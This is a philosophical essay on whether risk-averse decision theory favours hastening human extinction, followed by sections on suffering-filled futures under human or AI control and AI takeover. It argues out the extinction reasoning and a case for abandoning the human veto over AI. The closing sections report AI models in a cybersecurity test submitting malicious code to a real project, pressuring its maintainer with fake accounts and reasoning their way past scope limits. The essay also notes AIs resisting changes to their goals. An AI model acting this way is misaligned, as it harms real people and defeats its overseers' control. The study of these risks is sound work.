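None of these tests varies the modest future's value on its own. That value matters a good deal under REU, though it hardly matters under expected utility, where the great future contributes a thousand times as much. Pettigrew's 10¹¹ units stand for just ten years at the highest level of pleasure, although some versions of the modest future last a billion years. Raising the figure to about 7 × 10¹¹, or seventy such years, would put the Happy Future Fund ahead at k = 1.5. Raising it to a little over a hundred years would put the fund ahead at every k up to 2.6.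 Anyone who thinks an ordinary long future would be worth that much can reject the recommendation without giving up risk aversion.

### Changing the probabilities

Pettigrew describes his 1 percent chance of extinction as conservative. The philosopher Toby Ord puts it at 1 in 6, and in August 2022 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put it at 1 in 50. Pettigrew finds that, for k of 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation comes out ahead whatever the figure. This makes sense if the added probability of extinction is taken from the modest future, because the comparison between the great and suffering-filled futures then stays the same, while the modest future adds less to the case for survival.

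His result also doesn't depend on the size of the donation's effect, since he gets the same order when he varies the change in the probability of extinction from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100. The size would matter in a narrow range below the switching point. With k between about 1.38 and 1.41, a donor should give to the Happy Future Fund but would still prefer certain extinction to the status quo. Because qᵏ gets steeper as q grows, the first small cut in the chance of a great future lowers risk-weighted expected utility more, per unit of probability, than losing the rest does.

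The chance of a suffering-filled future matters much more. In the comments on Pettigrew's forum post *longtermism risk and extinction*, a reader asked what would happen if this chance were thousands or millions of times smaller. Pettigrew replied that the conclusion is "reasonably sensitive" to this, but that with greater risk aversion, extinction is recommended even at lower probabilities. On his numbers, greater risk aversion can offset only a limited drop in the probability. If the chance falls from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million, the switching point rises from 1.41 to about 1.94. At 1 in a billion, the modest future alone outweighs the suffering-filled one at any plausible k. The recommendation therefore depends on a guess about a very small probability, and an error of a factor of ten or so could overturn it.

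In Pettigrew's last test, both charities can spend part of the money on improving whatever future there is. Relative to the suffering-filled future, the modest future becomes n times as likely as before and the great future 2n times as likely. Since the modest future is already nearly certain, this roughly doubles the chance of a great future and divides the chance of a suffering-filled one by n. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund overtakes the Quiet End Foundation almost as soon as n rises. At k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it is still ahead at n = 9. Pettigrew concludes that, to be the better choice for a sufficiently risk-averse donor, the fund would have to shift its spending dramatically towards improving the future. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) argue that the possibility of reducing misery directly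 is a reason not to promote extinction at all.

The result can also depend on how a donation moves probability between the futures. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, a donation to the Quiet End Foundation takes 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of probability from each of the three futures other than extinction. This removes a fifth of the suffering-filled future's probability, which is 10⁻⁹, but one part in 5,000 of the great future's. The donation barely changes expected utility, because the great and suffering-filled futures are equal and opposite in value. At k = 1.5, Pettigrew calculates that it raises the risk-weighted score by about 3 billion units.

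If that donation instead took probability in proportion, as in the later paper, it would lower the score, because the modest future is worth 10¹³ units in the earlier version and would outweigh both extremes. The later paper gets its reversal from proportional changes, which are less open to the charge of favouring extinction from the start. But the reversal then occurs only because the paper also makes the modest future a hundred times less valuable and the suffering-filled future a hundred times more likely.

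### From the scores to a moral conclusion

A higher score shows that someone ought to donate only if the score measures what morality requires. Pettigrew sets out the premises that make this link. For his weaker conclusion, they amount to the following:

1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends when some of its inputs come from the person choosing and others from morality.
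2. The correct decision theory is REU.
3. Morality supplies the utilities. The person supplies the probabilities and the attitude to risk, provided these are rational and reasonable.
4. In our present situation, a moderately risk-averse person who chooses in this way gets the highest score by giving to the Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew concludes that anyone who is "even mildly" risk-averse ought to give to the Quiet End Foundation. That goes slightly further than the fourth premise, since a mildly risk-averse person can still be below the switching point. The third premise also has the odd consequence that one donor could have a duty to prevent extinction and another a duty to promote it, only because their attitudes to risk differ.

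The stronger conclusion removes that difference by giving everyone the same duty, including people who enjoy taking risks. Its argument keeps the first two premises but changes the third. The attitude to risk now comes from combining the attitudes of everyone the choice might affect, with extra weight for the more risk-averse. Pettigrew supports this change with a case in which the leader of a group of roped hikers must choose for all of them. The fourth premise must then be that the combined attitude is risk-averse enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

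He gives little evidence for that last claim. He cites experiments suggesting that most people today are risk-averse and expects the same of future populations, but he says only that the combined attitude is "perhaps" averse enough. Much depends on how one combines people's attitudes. As an illustration, Pettigrew suggests taking a weighted average of their risk functions. Suppose people with k = 2 get 98 percent of the weight and risk-neutral people get 2 percent, making the group's function 0.98p² + 0.02p. On his numbers, the group would then prefer the Happy Future Fund to the Quiet End Foundation. The risk-averse majority gives a 1 in 100,000 chance almost no weight, so the great future's weight in the average comes almost entirely from the risk-neutral minority. Averaging the values of k instead would give 1.98, and the group would prefer the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew leaves the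 method open, so his argument for the stronger conclusion is incomplete even if his principle about other people's attitudes is right.

Someone might reject the first premise and say that people's rights rule out working towards extinction, whatever REU recommends. Pettigrew doubts that this objection is enough. Greaves and MacAskill argue that most moral theories let very large stakes override other considerations, and he thinks a longtermist who accepts this reasoning when the aim is to save humanity can't easily reject it when the aim is extinction. One could also argue that the conclusion is so plainly wrong that it refutes REU.

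Pettigrew doesn't recommend that anyone act on the argument. In the Cardiff outline, he already counts himself among those who think we have no duty to hasten extinction, and in the January 2022 version he hopes the argument fails somewhere but can't find where. In the abstract of the published article, he remains agnostic about what to conclude. He offers the result as a challenge to longtermism. Longtermists often ask people to set aside their intuitions and follow the calculation, for example by funding a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction instead of bed nets that would almost certainly save lives. Pettigrew's argument has nearly the same form as theirs, and he thinks this casts doubt on their reasoning.

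## Does the argument for hastening extinction withstand its critics?

Pettigrew's donor can pay to prevent extinction, pay to hasten it or keep the money. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that someone who fears a miserable future could instead work on whatever might make it miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war or poverty. They expect this to be more feasible than promoting extinction, and it would also help people alive today.

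### Moving probability to a good future instead of an empty one

Suppose two projects cut the probability of a suffering-filled future by the same amount. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim that the project that moves this probability to good futures is better than the one that moves it to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. The step-by-step version of the REU formula gives a short proof. Let a, b and c be the chances of getting at least the empty, the modest and the great future:

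REU = utility of the suffering-filled future + r(a) × (step up to empty) + r(b) × (step up to modest) + r(c) × (step up to great)

Now take a small probability d away from the suffering-filled future. If it goes to the empty future, only a rises. If it goes to the modest future, a and b both rise, and if it goes to the great future, all three rise. Every step up is a gain, and r never falls as a chance rises, so each destination scores at least as well as the one before it. The modest future beats the empty one by

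[r(b + d) − r(b)] × (utility of modest − utility of empty)

which is positive for any strictly increasing r. The proof makes no assumption about k, so it holds for risk-seeking people too. In the harsher gamble from earlier, at k = 2, taking one percentage point from the suffering-filled future adds 1.81 to the score if it goes to the empty future, 1.95 if it goes to the modest future and 2.86 if it goes to the great one. Someone who follows maximin would be indifferent, since the worst outcome stays possible in all three cases. The modest future must also rank above the empty one, which it doesn't on some critical-level views.

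The proof compares projects that prevent equal amounts of misery, but real projects may not do so. On Pettigrew's numbers, the improvement from a suffering-filled future to extinction is about a hundred million times as large as the improvement from extinction to the modest future. A project's value therefore depends mainly on how much probability it takes from the suffering-filled future, and it hardly matters whether that probability goes to extinction or to the modest future.

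A donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the chance of a suffering-filled future by only about 10⁻¹², and about 99.999 percent of the probability it moves into extinction comes from the modest future. At k = 1.5, the donation also loses some of its benefit by making the good futures less likely. A project that took three-fifths as much probability from the suffering-filled future as the donation does, and moved all of it to the modest future, would raise the score by the same amount.

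When Pettigrew considers spending on a better future, he lets both charities do it. This keeps the comparison between them even, but it gives neither an advantage over a charity that only improves the future. In his test, the shared spending can halve the chance of a suffering-filled future. At k = 1.5 this would add about 750 billion units to the score, while the Quiet End Foundation's effect on extinction adds about 9 million. Nearly all the good that either charity did would then come from the work they share.

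Kowalczyk and Venkatesh themselves raise a better answer, which is that threats of lasting misery are hard to eliminate and may return, whereas extinction happens only once. If the danger were spread evenly over the ten million centuries of Pettigrew's long futures, a direct project would have to remove it completely for about 60 centuries to match one donation to the Quiet End Foundation. But an even spread doesn't fit his model, in which the misery lasts for the full billion years and so must begin early. Work done in the next few centuries could then remove much of the danger. The answer is stronger if the misery comes in shorter periods that could begin at any time, although each of those would be less bad.

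Nobody has good estimates of how much either kind of project would achieve. The reply also leaves Pettigrew's ranking of the futures unchanged. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that extinction sooner might be better than later if those were the only options, but they argue that a donor has others.

### Side effects of seeking extinction

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that any real attempt to end humanity could be as peaceful as the one Pettigrew imagines. Universal agreement is very unlikely, so they expect an attempt would involve violence. If it failed, it could leave the survivors in a poorer, less cooperative world where lasting misery was more likely than before.

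On Pettigrew's numbers, a tiny side effect of this kind would reverse the result. At k = 1.5, the donation loses its advantage over the status quo if one part in 17 million of the probability meant for extinction goes to the suffering-filled future instead. An attempt to end humanity would therefore have to be about 17 million times as likely to succeed as to cause a billion years of misery. With greater risk aversion the required ratio falls, but never below about ten million, because at that ratio the attempt would add as much probability to the suffering-filled future as it removed. It is hard to see how anyone could be confident of meeting either ratio.

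A defender of the argument can reply that side effects are a reason not to act on it, and Pettigrew doesn't want anyone to act on it. He uses his charities to work out what REU would imply if extinction could be brought about without them. Side effects don't change that implication, so anyone who finds it unacceptable needs a different objection.

### Does the conclusion discredit the rule?

Part of REU's appeal is that it makes sense of ordinary people's caution. In the comments on *longtermism risk and extinction*, the reader who asked about smaller probabilities, whom Pettigrew addresses as Richard, argues that the result undermines this appeal. Ordinary people, Richard says, would think someone insane for even asking whether to destroy the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million risk of a dystopia, when the future is "vastly more likely to be extremely wonderful". If REU is supposed to describe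 their attitude to risk, Richard concludes, it does so very badly.

Pettigrew replies that expected utility faces the same problem. Few people would choose to raise the chance that humanity lasts a billion years by 1 in 10¹⁴ over saving a million lives now. He also suggests that ordinary people may be rejecting total hedonistic utilitarianism, the view of value in his model, rather than Buchak's rule.

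The commenter accepts neither answer, saying first that expected utility doesn't rest on intuition alone, so an unintuitive result counts less against it than against REU. Pettigrew tells another reader that Buchak has an argument that goes beyond intuitions about cases, but he concedes that it is complicated and might not have the same force. On values, the commenter says the argument needs only the premise that the worst dystopias are at least as bad as the best utopias are good. It seems unlikely that people refuse to destroy the world because they think a billion years of suffering wouldn't be very bad.

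The commenter's question differs somewhat from the one Pettigrew's donor faces. In Pettigrew's model, the great future is a hundred times as likely as the suffering-filled one, but its chance is still only 1 in 100,000. The world the donor would give up will almost certainly be modestly good. If the great future had an even chance instead, k would have to reach about 19, far above Buchak's limit of about 2.6, before certain extinction scored higher than survival. So with any reasonable attitude to risk, REU does not favour destroying a world that has a good chance of becoming wonderful.

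Most people would probably find that appalling too, but here a disagreement about values could plausibly explain their reaction. Someone can agree that a billion years of misery would be as bad as Pettigrew says and still think that a long, ordinary future is worth more than ten years of bliss for today's population. If that future were worth about 270 years of such bliss, survival would score higher than certain extinction at every k up to 2.6.

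People may also have reasons for wanting humanity to continue that an impartial total leaves out. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the most important reasons for prolonging the species are partial ones, which depend on the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Extinction would cut short work they care about that needs successors to continue it. Some generation must suffer this loss whenever the end comes, but each generation that might be the last has a reason to postpone it. Handfield expects the impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, even without giving bad outcomes extra weight. If Handfield is right, horror at extinction is weak evidence against REU, and giving up REU would not remove every argument for extinction.

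The commenter also considers whether ordinary caution might instead consist of ignoring very unlikely events and putting extra weight on sure things. In Pettigrew's model, ignoring both very unlikely futures would leave only the modest future and extinction, and survival would be clearly better than extinction. But the commenter thinks such a rule would be plainly irrational. The objection gives good reason to doubt that REU and Pettigrew's values are both right, but it doesn't settle which to give up. Pettigrew expects many readers to blame the longtermist's view of value, or consequentialism.

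### What human extinction would leave behind

In Pettigrew's model, extinction is the safe option, with no chance of anything worse to follow. Mogensen (2023) objects in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that this "stacks the deck" in favour of extinction for anyone averse to risk. Extinction is free of risk only if human welfare is all that counts. An event that killed every human might leave most other animals alive, and something else might then take control of advanced technology in our part of the universe.

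AI is the most important example. Mogensen cites Toby Ord's estimate that most of this century's existential risk comes from AI, and notes that human values are much easier to predict than those of an AI that had escaped human control. For a risk-averse person, this difference in predictability could make human survival the safer choice.

Lavazza and Vilaça proposed in 2024 that humanity should prepare artificial successors to carry on if a catastrophe wiped us out. They also suggested that a superintelligent AI that destroyed humanity might itself be a reasonably satisfactory successor. In a commentary on their article, Erler (*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, 2024) argues that this plan could fail when the catastrophe is a rogue AI, because that AI might block the chosen successors or take the computing power they needed. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might be able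 to resist if it were ready in time. But Erler points out that a friendly network strong enough to do that should also be strong enough to save the humans.

Erler thinks a rogue AI is unlikely to be a worthy successor itself. In the standard scenarios, people build a powerful tool, usually without consciousness, and don't design it to have a life worth living. It then pursues the goal they gave it in a way they never intended. Even a brilliant successor might have little value if it had no experiences. Erler compares this to extending one's life by years of sleepwalking, during which one might master chess or finish a novel without being aware of it.

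An AI takeover could therefore lead to any of the four futures, and even the empty one is unlikely to come about painlessly. If the machines were conscious, their lives could be wonderful, mediocre or terrible, and there could be enormous numbers of them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention that humans might also survive without power. A takeover is thus a further gamble, so Pettigrew's score for extinction doesn't apply to it. By the earlier threshold, which leaves aside any good futures that machines might have, the case for raising the chance of human extinction fails at k = 1.5 if more than about one extinction in 17 million would lead to a suffering-filled future. Few people who take the possibility of conscious machines seriously could put the chance that low.

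Other civilisations matter even though humans don't affect them, because REU ranks whole outcomes, and an outcome includes whatever happens elsewhere in the universe. Mogensen supposes a 60 percent chance that life exists only on Earth, a 20 percent chance that the rest of the universe contains 10²⁵ units of happiness, and a 20 percent chance that it contains as much suffering. With Pettigrew's other figures unchanged, survival then scores higher than extinction at every whole-number k up to 21.

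The reversal happens because a great future on Earth is no longer the best possible outcome. A happy universe would be a million times better, so the great future no longer gets the near-total discount that applies to an unlikely best outcome. If the universe is full of suffering, for instance, a great future and a suffering-filled future on Earth both rank near the bottom. Their weights are then fairly similar relative to their probabilities. The great future is a hundred times as probable, and at k = 2 it gets about eighty times the weight. Mogensen calls these assumptions very crude. They also require the donor to care about the value of the whole universe, not only the difference a donation makes.

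### Certain extinction and a slightly higher chance of it

Suppose none of these replies works, and the empty future really does score higher than humanity's prospects. It still doesn't follow that making the empty future slightly more likely would be an improvement. The following gamble, with invented numbers and k = 2, is a counterexample. The great future has utility 100 and probability 0.50, the modest future 10 and 0.20, the empty future 0 and 0.15, and the suffering-filled future −100 and 0.15. The expected utility is 37, but the risk-weighted score is

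−100 + 0.85² × 100 + 0.70² × 10 + 0.50² × 90 = −0.35

A certain empty future scores 0, so it ranks slightly above this gamble. If 1 percent of the probability of each other future moves to the empty one, the score falls to −0.64. The table shows what happens as more of the probability moves.

| Share of the other futures' probability that remains | Probability of the empty future | REU |
|---|---|---|
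| 100% | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| 99% | 0.1585 | −0.64 |
| 90% | 0.235 | −2.98 |
| 50% | 0.575 | −7.59 |
| 10% | 0.915 | −2.70 |
| 1% | 0.9915 | −0.30 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 |

The score keeps falling until about half the probability has moved to the empty future, and it doesn't return to −0.35 until that future is about 99 percent likely. Someone with this attitude to risk would choose a certain empty future over the original gamble, but should oppose almost any change that makes it more likely without making it certain.

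This is because the good and bad futures lose weight at different rates. In the original gamble, the two good futures together add 27.4 to the score and the suffering-filled future takes away 27.75. Removing 1 percent of the probability of these three futures lowers the good futures' contribution by about 2 percent, because the rule squares their chances. It reduces the amount the suffering-filled future takes away by only about 0.9 percent, because the weight of an unlikely worst outcome is roughly proportional to its probability. The score therefore loses about 0.55 and gains about 0.26.

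The good futures lose weight faster in Pettigrew's model too. At k = 1.5, removing 1 percent of the probability of survival reduces what the good futures add to the score by 1.5 percent and what the suffering-filled future takes away by 1 percent. But REU discounts the unlikely great future so heavily that the suffering-filled future takes away about 3.6 times as much as the good futures add. The 1 percent reduction is therefore the larger amount, and a small move towards extinction raises the score. In general, when the suffering-filled future is very unlikely, such a move raises the score only if that future takes away more than about k times what the good futures add.

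As risk aversion increases in Pettigrew's model, the answer to the first question changes when k is about 1.38, and the answer to the second changes when k is about 1.41. In the gamble above, the two answers differ for k from about 2.0 to 3.7. The range is much narrower in Pettigrew's model because a remote chance loses weight much faster than an even chance as k rises. Increasing k by 0.1 cuts the weight of a 1 in 100,000 chance of the best outcome by more than two-thirds, but cuts the weight of an even chance by only about 7 percent.

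Even the most risk-averse attitude that Buchak considers reasonable would not justify a small push towards extinction when the tails are as large as those in this gamble. Making the suffering-filled future slightly less likely would raise the score much more. Moving one percentage point of probability from that future to the modest one raises the score from −0.35 to 1.50, which makes survival preferable to a certain empty future.

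## How could the future go terribly wrong under human control, and under AI?

A risk-averse person has good reason to try to prevent futures full of suffering, but it isn't obvious whether that means keeping humans in charge. Such futures could come about under human or AI control, often in similar ways, because people and AIs could both use sentient beings without caring how they feel.

### Suffering and waste

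Writers on s-risks often count any future with an enormous amount of suffering, even if its total value is positive. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses such a definition, covering suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". If a galaxy held a thousand happy lives for every miserable one, the miserable could still vastly outnumber everyone alive today, but on the total view the galaxy would be well worth having. The likelihood of an s-risk depends heavily on the definition. *S-risks*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats some future suffering as very likely, possibly far more than Earth has seen so far, but outcomes worse than extinction as very unlikely. Here, a future counts as suffering-filled only if its total value is far below zero.

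An empty or modest future, by contrast, would not be terrible, though it would lose nearly all the value the future could have had. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, treats astronomical suffering, extinction and a lack of positive value as separate disasters, partly because measures against one may make another more likely. People arguing about AI can easily conflate these disasters. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions two reasons a utilitarian might favor delay: the AIs we create might lack morally valuable consciousness, or misaligned AI might cause immense suffering. A risk-averse person should treat these possibilities very differently, since an empty future is far from the worst outcome.

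The table sets out the main routes to a suffering-filled future under each kind of control.

| Route | Under human control | Under AI control | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate cruelty | A sadistic or vengeful ruler, perhaps in a permanent dictatorship | Spite that emerges in training, or a goal with its sign reversed | Few agents want suffering for its own sake |
| By-product | Farmed animals, wildlife on other planets, neglected digital minds | Worker minds and simulations that serve an indifferent AI | Useful minds may not need to suffer |
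| Conflict | War and threats between states | Threats between AIs with different goals | Both sides lose if a threat fails and one of them carries it out |
| Lock-in | Rulers who use AI to make today's moral errors permanent | A dominant AI that protects its first goals from change | Many errors would waste value without causing mass suffering |

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) also includes natural s-risks, which occur without anyone's involvement, such as wild animals suffering on many planets. Baumann finds these less worrying because nobody has seen signs of life elsewhere and there is little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering.

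### Cruel rulers and reversed goals

Psychologists have found that Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together. Citing Althaus and Baumann's 2020 work on malevolent leaders, DiGiovanni infers that people who want to cause suffering may be unusually good at manipulating others and unusually keen on power. Sadists are rare, but many people think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or reform requires, and hostility to other groups can strengthen this desire for retribution. A vengeful ruler with advanced technology could punish people for as long as the regime lasted.

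Past tyrannies have ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or another country won a war. AI surveillance and AI police that never disobey could rule out some of these endings, which is one reason 80,000 Hours takes the possibility of a perpetual dictatorship seriously. If the dictator keeps the final say, this is still a human-led future, so human control alone doesn't protect against it. But permanent totalitarianism would not always produce a suffering-filled future. If most subjects had dull, frightened lives that were still worth living, the future would have modest value. For its total value to fall far below zero, most lives would have to be worse than no life at all, or the regime would have to create miserable minds in very large numbers.

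An AI with the wrong goals is less likely to be cruel, because most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. DiGiovanni describes some exceptions. Training might favour spite for the same reasons that evolution did, or an AI might imitate the vengeful people in its training data. There could also be a near miss, in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI good values. An AI that cares about sentient minds but has a mistaken idea of happiness could fill the universe with minds in pain. In a small precedent, OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as many of them as it could.

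Progress in alignment could raise the risk of near misses before lowering it, because an AI has to take suffering into account before a sign error in its goals can make it pursue suffering. Alignment also helps malevolent people control the AIs they build. For these reasons DiGiovanni doubts that alignment research reliably reduces s-risks, although it should reduce the danger from indifferent AIs.

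### Suffering as a by-product

Factory farming is the clearest precedent for suffering that nobody intends. Farmers confine animals because that is the cheapest way to meet demand for meat, eggs and milk. According to DiGiovanni, meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and the number had reached about 70 billion by 2020. Baumann doesn't count even this as an s-risk that has come true, because an s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. Settlers could cause suffering on that scale if they took farms to other planets, or if they introduced wildlife there and left it to suffer hunger and disease. Meat grown from cells might end factory farming first, but people who value untouched nature might still want to spread wildlife.

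Digital minds could make the problem much larger. Bentham's Bulldog argues that they will probably make up nearly all future sentient beings, because if they are possible, their owners could make them in enormous numbers. A civilisation might use them as workers, characters in violent entertainment or research subjects. Sufficiently detailed simulations might also create some by accident. People have often mistreated those unlike themselves, and Bentham's Bulldog expects that most would ignore even a superintelligent AI that told them wild animal suffering was a serious matter.

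An AI in control would have many of the same uses for such minds. It might simulate people to learn about human psychology, or simulate other civilisations to predict how they would act. Baumann adds that pain might make artificial learners more efficient, since it proved useful in evolution. If useful minds that don't suffer were only slightly harder to build, human control would have an advantage, because people with only weak sympathy for digital minds might make the extra effort, while an AI without any sympathy would not. But people might also create vast numbers of sentient beings for their own sake and neglect some of them, whereas an AI that cared nothing for life would have no wish to spread it.

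More optimistically, minds designed to be happy might also be more productive, which would give an indifferent AI practical reasons to make its workers happy. Nobody yet knows whether digital minds can feel anything, let alone whether happy ones would work better.

### Conflict, drift and locked-in error

AIs with different goals could fight for the same reasons that states do, for example because each hides its strength or can't trust the other to keep an agreement. One might threaten to create suffering to force the other to give way, even if neither wanted suffering. Both would be better off compromising, which is a reason to expect capable AIs to try, but people also lose from most wars and still fight them. A threat to torture digital minds works only on someone who cares about those minds, so an AI with good values could be an easier target.

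Value drift is a slower danger. Bentham's Bulldog expects that, over very long periods, the values that spread most efficiently will survive, whether or not anyone today would endorse them. That applies to humans and to a population of competing AIs whose values nobody guides. Spreading efficiently doesn't inherently favour misery, so drift seems more likely to waste the future than to fill it with suffering. But it could still remove any sympathy that had been limiting the other dangers.

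Bentham's Bulldog finds it frightening to stop drift by fixing today's values in place, since any past society that had done so would have preserved its cruelties. AI makes fixing values much easier. DiGiovanni explains that an AI with settled goals will judge any proposed change to itself by those goals, so it will tend to resist changing them. It can also copy itself exactly, which no dynasty or church has been able to do. A dominant AI could preserve its own errors this way, and a human government could use obedient AIs to preserve human errors.

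### If someone seizes power

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson compares an AI seizing power with a person or small group using AI to seize it. He starts from the claim that the average AI will probably live up to human moral standards better than the average person does. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still sometimes does. But AI developers can choose what to reward, and they can monitor an AI's behaviour and even its reasoning far more closely than anyone can monitor a child's.

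But the AI or person who seizes power may not be average. Davidson accepts that AI values are much more uncertain than human ones, and that a seizure of power selects for bad values in both groups. An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the comparison. Scores for values follow a bell curve in each group, and higher is better. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. Anyone who scores below −1 will seize power if they can. About 16 percent of humans and 25 percent of AIs fall below that line. Those humans average −1.5 and those AIs average −2.8, even though AIs as a whole score higher.

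Davidson then argues that this picture is too simple, because whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term aims than on whether they respect laws, property and other people's freedom. An AI might therefore lack restraint and still have good values. Suppose, in the example, that the least restrained 16 percent of humans and 25 percent of AIs seize power, and that restraint has a correlation of 0.3 with good values in both groups. The humans who seize power now average about −0.5 and the AIs about −0.1, so the AIs are slightly ahead. They stay ahead as long as the correlation is below about 0.44. If the correlation is higher among humans than among AIs, because people who grab power tend to be callous and self-obsessed, the AIs' lead grows.

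Averages are not enough for a risk-averse person, however. With the correlation at 0.3, about 5 percent of the AIs that seize power score below −5, and almost no humans do. Bell curves may be misleading that far out, and Davidson suspects that the human distribution has a long tail of bad outcomes. He thinks humans are more likely to commit atrocities out of sadism or revenge, motives that an AI with alien values would lack. A dictator who already had everything might behave better than expected, since much cruelty is a means of gaining or keeping power. But humans might also handle threats and commitments badly, unless they took advice from AIs. On balance, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad.

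Davidson's point about alien values covers only deliberate cruelty. An AI whose only goal was accurate prediction could still run simulations full of miserable beings, with no sympathy to restrain it. Davidson also compares how bad the two seizures of power would be, but not how likely they are, and neither resembles a handover that people choose after years of testing.

### The case for reflective successors

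Bentham's Bulldog defends a chosen handover of that kind, but only given strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, either from their behaviour when they could get away with misbehaving or from research that lets people inspect their motives. The AIs should be better philosophers than the best humans, have stable preferences but revise them for good reasons, and have no wish to lock in their current values. They should also be vastly more intelligent than people and have a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. Before the handover, humans should spend a period making the largest decisions in consultation with the AIs.

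The argument for then giving up the human veto is that people would use it in the wrong places. An amateur with a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play. Human societies correct the moral errors they least mind correcting, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones people would refuse to give up even on good advice. A handover could happen gradually, through political rights for digital minds, and could leave people in charge of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. To guard against a company or government building AIs to serve itself, Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring AIs from several developers to agree on a plan.

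Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world would be worth less than a tenth as much as the best world, and that an unguided world would be worth less than a tenth as much as a compromise world. If the best world is worth 100, the default human future is therefore worth less than 1. No calculation supports these guesses. They also describe lost value rather than terrible outcomes, since a world worth 1 is modest but not terrible. The claim that human rule could fill the universe with suffering rests on a separate argument about neglected digital minds, for which the blogger gives no probability.

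### The case for expecting worse from AI

One argument for expecting AI to use the future much worse than humans would is that an AI takeover would cast doubt on the AI's values. Developers are trying hard to build AIs that don't seize power, so if one did, their methods would have failed at something they cared about a great deal. It would be optimistic to assume that the same methods had given it good values. Davidson accepts part of this argument, but thinks that restraint might be harder to instil than good values.

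Human values are also easier to predict, as Mogensen noted. Most people like friendship, love, games and pleasure, and even a selfish ruler would probably keep some of these. Tomasik (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, warns that a rogue AI that colonised the galaxy might not care about preventing the suffering of weaker creatures. Training may make such indifference worse. Davidson expects future AIs to learn mostly from automated tasks that reward speed and efficient use of resources, and only a little from people who reward kindness. An AI with those drives might use the future for something almost worthless by human standards, although Davidson still expects it to create a good deal of value. If developers judge work by how good it looks, training can also reward an AI for deceiving them.

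Continued human control also gives people time to investigate ethics and the nature of consciousness, with help from AIs, before deciding which successors to trust, if any. Disagreement among people offers some protection too, because no single mistaken view is likely to direct everything. Copies of one AI would share the same mistakes, and AIs from different companies might share many mistakes if they had learned from similar data. But this argument for human control is only as strong as the institutions that allow people to disagree. It gives no support to a human dictatorship, and little to a society that ignores its own research.

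Bentham's Bulldog agrees that giving a misaligned AI control of the world would be extremely bad, and most of the arguments above concern such an AI. The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone could verify an AI's values well enough, and about how badly people would manage without a handover.

### How kind are present models?

Both arguments for AI begin with the models people use now. In January 2025, Davidson described them as "really nice and ethical", and in June 2026 Bentham's Bulldog called AIs already nicer, friendlier and more reflective than people. The most detailed test of such claims since then began by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge with access to the live internet. AISI ran the challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or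 organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had turned off the safeguards the company uses in its general-release models.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If this description had been an honest mistake, the attack would reveal little about the model's values.

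Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

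The model often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it saw a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use these assistants keep such files too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was to finish the task, but they describe their evidence for the cause as indirect.

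The researchers then gave eight models 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent. Four other models did so in 0.3 to 8 percent of runs, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 usually held back because of practical obstacles, not because it judged the attack wrong. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

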